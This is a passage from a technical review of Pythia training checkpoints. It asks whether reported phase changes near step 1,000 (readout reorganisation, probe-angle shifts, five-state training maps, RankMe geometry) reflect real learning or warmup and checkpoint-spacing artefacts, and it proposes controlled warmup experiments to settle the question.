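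Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, saved checkpoints of a 160-million-parameter model every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000. They wanted to study a temporary dip below chance on a test of identifying which of two people a sentence refers to, and they found its lowest point at step 2,850. The nearest released checkpoint is at step 3,000, and a researcher using only the released checkpoints could not have told how long the dip lasted.

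Dahiya and Blondin's run may also have unintentionally used a different warmup from the released model. Its loss differed from the released model's by 0.287 nats at step 1,000, but by no more than 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards. A different warmup would produce a large early gap that mostly closes later, but so could a small delay for some other reason while the loss is falling fast. Dahiya and Blondin list a peak learning rate and a cosine schedule but no warmup length, so the comparison can't establish whether warmup caused the gap.

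### The readout and early test scores

A model can contain the information needed for a task before its outputs show it. He and colleagues give an example from the billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model ranked the incorrect "is" above "are". When they decoded the same internal state with the readout from the end of training, "are" ranked higher. The internal state already distinguished singular from plural, but the readout at step 1,000 did not yet use the distinction.

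Researchers located the main reorganisation of the readout between steps 512 and about 1,600 in three Pythia sizes. They combined six measures of change between adjacent checkpoints, including how far the features' directions had rotated, and looked for the window in which the measures rose together. As a control, they shifted each measure in time independently, which breaks any alignment between them. The measures were more strongly aligned in the original data than in the shifted versions.

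That control rules out a chance alignment, but the learning-rate schedule and the checkpoint grid affect all six measures at once and could align them without any special event in the readout. Warmup also ends in this window. A test that uses one checkpoint at a time gives better evidence. In the same period, a simple classifier began to identify word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the readout's rows. The readout had therefore acquired new content, regardless of what determined the timing.

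The timing depends on the training recipe. In the 31-million-parameter models described earlier, raising the learning rate of the readout alone meant that the outputs reflected what the internal states contained earlier in training, with little effect on the final loss. A test score that starts to rise near step 1,000 may therefore show when the readout improved rather than when the model learned the underlying distinction.

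In *PolyPythias*, runs with different seeds gave the most similar benchmark answers near step 1,000, where agreement, corrected for chance, reached about 0.7 before falling to about 0.5 by step 10,000. The researchers suspect that the early agreement is an artefact, because all the models may begin by choosing the same wrong answers. If so, the peak marks the point where they stop sharing those answers. Accuracy began to improve at around the same time, so something real was changing, but the peak in agreement is not separate evidence of that change.

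### How far representations move between checkpoints

*PolyPythias* also directly measures how fast internal representations change. The researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, on each checkpoint's representations for each of seven tasks, such as recognising parts of speech and named entities. They then calculated the angle between the probes from consecutive checkpoints. An angle of 0° means that both probes use the same directions in the representations, and 90° means that their directions do not overlap at all.

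The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed roughly level until step 10,000 and then fell to about 20° by the end. The researchers note that it roughly follows the learning rate, which peaks near step 2,000 at the end of warmup. The plateau fits this too, since the learning rate is still at 99% of its peak at step 10,000. It falls to 55% by step 72,000 and 10% by the end.

On the full grid, the later fall cannot come from checkpoint spacing, because every gap after step 1,000 is the same length. The angle would fall if the learning rate were lower or if the model had less left to learn. The early rise is harder to interpret because the gaps and the learning rate grow together. Comparing only checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would remove the effect of the gaps. However, the cumulative learning rate over the first three intervals would still increase, from the equivalent of 350 steps at the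 peak rate to 935 and then 1,000, so warmup alone could make the angle rise and then level off.

The researchers do not state which checkpoints they compared for this measure. If they used the same subset as for the benchmarks, the gaps between checkpoints grew from 488 steps to 2,000 and then to 10,000, and the peak near step 2,000 would reflect the change between steps 1,000 and 3,000. Whichever checkpoints they used, the spacing changes close to the reported peak.

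The curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.94, but the shared warmup and checkpoint grid could explain this correlation, just as they could explain agreement between seeds. The bend near step 2,000 is therefore best treated as spurious until a run with a different warmup reproduces it.

The probes' scores are better evidence about learning because each score depends on a single checkpoint. They started to improve near step 1,000, rose rapidly until about step 10,000 and then stayed stable for most tasks in the larger models. The models did learn linguistic distinctions in this period, but the scores don't support a sharp boundary at step 2,000.

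### The five-state training maps

*PolyPythias* uses all 154 checkpoints and five states at every model size for its training maps. The table gives the average step at which the runs moved from each state to the next, with the standard deviation across seeds. The last row leaves out the two runs with loss spikes.

| Parameters | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
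| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

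The paper's text places the first change near step 1,000 and the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but in the table every second and third change comes after step 10,000. A later passage matches the table on those two changes. The table is more reliable because it contains the measured values, and it shows only the 160-million-parameter model changing state near step 1,000.

The standard deviation of zero for that model means only that all ten runs changed state at the same checkpoint. If the change fell between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the runs could have differed by up to 1,000 steps and the standard deviation would still be zero. That interval contains the end of warmup and the last increase in checkpoint spacing, so the timing is suspicious.

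The other model sizes had the same 1,430-step warmup, but their first change came thousands of steps later, so the end of warmup cannot be enough by itself to create a new state. It might still have determined the boundary in the 160-million-parameter model, if that model's weight statistics happened to be close to a division between two states at the time.

The later boundaries suggest a different problem, that the hidden Markov model may have divided a continuous drift into separate states. After its first change, the 14-million-parameter model spent about 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps in the remaining four states. Dividing a quantity that drifts at a steady speed would produce almost exactly this pattern. At 70 million parameters the states get steadily longer, as they would if the drift slowed down. This explanation is an inference from the published timing of the boundaries,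 and the researchers do not propose it.

The changes are also small enough to be explained by gradual drift, without a sudden jump in the weights. When the stable 410-million-parameter runs moved from the third state to the fourth, the three most important statistics changed by only 0.42 to 0.50, apparently in standard deviations. If a statistic changed in a straight line and we divided that line into five equal parts, its average would change by 0.69 standard deviations from one part to the next.

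The way the researchers standardised the statistics across seeds, "for each checkpoint within each model size", could undermine this reading. If they standardised each checkpoint separately, they removed the average drift shared by the seeds, so it could not have created the states. The states would then have to reflect differences between seeds or changes in how the statistics vary together. If they standardised all the checkpoints of one size together, the drift remained. The code would show which method they used.

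There is little evidence that the states track ability in stable runs. The time a run spent in each state accounted for 3% of the variation in final accuracy at 160 million parameters, 41% at 70 million, 64% at 31 million and 75% at 14 million. With ten runs and four independent state counts, a regression on pure noise would account for 44% on average, and none of the observed values is high enough to rule out chance.

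The maps in *PolyPythias*, like Elgaar and Amiri's, all come from runs with one schedule. The paper says that connecting the states to the formation of circuits may require interventions on training.

### Geometric phases during and after warmup

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, report an early phase that they explicitly associate with warmup. They calculated RankMe, the estimate of dimensions mentioned earlier, from the internal representation of the last token in many passages. If direction $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the variance, RankMe is

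$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

RankMe is 100 when variation is spread equally over 100 directions and 1 when it lies along a single direction. In the Pythia and OLMo-2 models, RankMe fell rapidly while the learning rate was rising, and the models produced repetitive text. RankMe then grew two- to threefold and later fell again.

RankMe is computed from one checkpoint at a time, so a longer gap between checkpoints cannot inflate it, but the gap can make the timing of a minimum less certain. If the lowest measured value is at step 1,000, the real minimum could lie anywhere from step 512 to step 2,000, so a minimum can easily appear to coincide with the end of warmup.

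Li and colleagues found the same three phases when they varied the number of passages, passage length, dataset and layer, so the result does not depend on how they took the measurement. These checks do not test whether the learning-rate schedule caused the phases, because they all use models from the same training runs. The first phase also appeared in a second model family, which is more useful evidence, but it coincided with warmup there too, as it would if the schedule caused it.

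Their argument for a deeper cause comes from small models that they can analyse mathematically. In these models, similar phases can arise when some tokens are much more common than others and the representation has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Early training then concentrates on the most common tokens, which use few directions, and rarer tokens add more directions later. This could plausibly explain a collapse followed by an expansion. The argument counts against a schedule effect only if the small models show the phases at a constant learning rate. Even then, it would show that such phases don't require warmup in general, but not how much warmup contributed to their timing in Pythia.

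This objection applies less to the later phases. The models' predictions matched the frequencies of short word sequences most closely late in the expansion, and accuracy on factual questions improved mostly during the contraction that followed. The learning rate falls smoothly from the end of warmup to the end of training, so these changes need another explanation, although the gradual fall may have affected their timing.

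Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, find a sharper change at an earlier step. They describe each document's representation at each layer by two numbers, which measure how far the document's tokens lie from those of other documents and how many directions the tokens spread over. When these numbers are plotted against each other, the later layers of fully trained models from five architecture families all fall in the same small region, which the researchers call the working phase.

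The researchers then followed the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through 19 checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of later-layer states in the working phase rose from almost zero to a large majority. They interpret this as a phase transition and note that there is no checkpoint between the two steps, so the change could have taken up to 256 steps.

The share could also jump without an abrupt change in the model. A state counts only if it lies inside the region, so if the states for most documents move together, they will cross the border at about the same time, even if they move slowly and steadily. Another of their measures, which does not rely on the border, estimates how much a representation's movement through one layer continues into the next. It dropped to near zero in the same interval. This makes a real reorganisation more likely, but its speed remains unknown, and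 it has been measured in one run of one model size.

The end of warmup cannot have caused the boundary, because the learning rate was only 36% of its peak at step 512 and was rising linearly both before and after the interval. The rise itself could still have determined when the boundary appeared, since the cumulative learning rate quadrupled between the two checkpoints.

Song and colleagues also saw the number of directions within a document fall sharply, recover and fall again late in training. They compare this to the geometric phases that Li and colleagues describe. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring, but it does not rule out the learning-rate schedule as the cause, because both groups analysed models trained with the same Pythia recipe.

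### Similar phases at different steps

Changing the training recipe is a better test. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* compares Pythia with two sizes of GPT-2 trained by another group and with 18 models that Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained themselves. Those 18 models used three architectures: the Pythia transformer, a modern recurrent network called RWKV, and Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state. They analysed 1,418 checkpoints in total.

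At each checkpoint, they fitted the probabilities that a model gave to words in about 78,000 sentences. The predictors were how common the word was, how often it followed the previous four words, and how similar its meaning was to the context. The weight shifted from the frequency of single words to the frequency of five-word sequences, and then settled. This order appeared in every group of models, although the groups differed in training text, batch size and the steps at which checkpoints were saved.

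The other models generally entered the phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models. They also processed only about half a million tokens per step, compared with about 2 million for Pythia, so they generally needed less than a quarter as many tokens. The phases therefore did not begin at the same step or token count across the models.

Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, although every size had the same warmup. If the end of warmup had produced the boundary, it would have come at the same step in all of them. Measuring training progress by cumulative learning rate instead of steps would put the largest model's phases even earlier, because its peak rate was only about an eighth of the 70-million-parameter model's. This is a weak objection to that measure, though, since a given learning rate can have a different effect in a larger network.

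The shift from single words to longer sequences and the formation of induction heads are the best-supported changes in this part of training. Both are directly evident in the models' behaviour and also occur under other training recipes. The exact step is much less certain. Michaelov and colleagues used only steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 in this part of the Pythia runs. They also matched each architecture's original settings where possible, so they did not vary warmup on its own.

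### The missing runs

No published experiment varies the warmup of a Pythia model and then dates the changes near step 1,000. The closest is by He and colleagues, who halved the warmup of a small model and dated its readout features, as described earlier. Both runs lasted 10 billion tokens, or about 4,800 steps, so they also cover the period around step 1,000. Anyone with suitable checkpoints from the two runs could measure previous-token attention, RankMe and the angle between probes without training another model. With one run per condition, only a large shift in timing would be convincing.

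A more complete test would train the 160-million-parameter model with warmups of 715, 1,430 and 2,860 steps, using five seeds for each warmup, and save a checkpoint every 50 steps until step 4,000. Biderman and colleagues report 1,030 GPU-hours for a full run of this size, so the fifteen short runs would take about 430 GPU-hours in total.

Suppose this model's first change of state really happens at step 1,500. With a 2,860-step warmup, the change would move to about step 2,930 if the end of warmup causes it, move to about step 2,120 if it follows cumulative learning rate, and stay at step 1,500 if it depends on the amount of text the model has seen. The first two predictions fall between the same two checkpoints on the released schedule, so a repeat run could distinguish them only if it saved checkpoints more often.

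A smaller experiment could test only the bend in the angle between probes. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) describes how to resume Pythia models from their released optimiser states and continue training on the text that came next in the original run. In one comparison, the researchers gave every checkpoint the same learning rate so that its place in the original schedule would not affect the result. Using this method, researchers could restart the 160-million-parameter model at step 1,000 and hold the learning rate at 70% of its peak for 2,000 steps, while a control completes the normal warmup. The two runs would take about 30 GPU-hours in total. If the bend appeared only in the control, warmup would be its cause.

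The original Pythia release, which is still public, provides a partial test of batch size. Three of the model sizes in it used batches of 4 million tokens instead of 2 million. However, it has almost no checkpoints from the warmup period because its developers had not yet begun saving them at powers of two.

The training maps need a different control. Researchers could first fit the same five-state model to artificial weight statistics that drift smoothly, with noise similar to that in the real runs. If the artificial runs also produced evenly spaced states with little variation between seeds, the published maps would give no evidence of distinct stages. Researchers could then train the 14-million-parameter model for a full run at a constant learning rate to see which of its four boundaries depend on the schedule.
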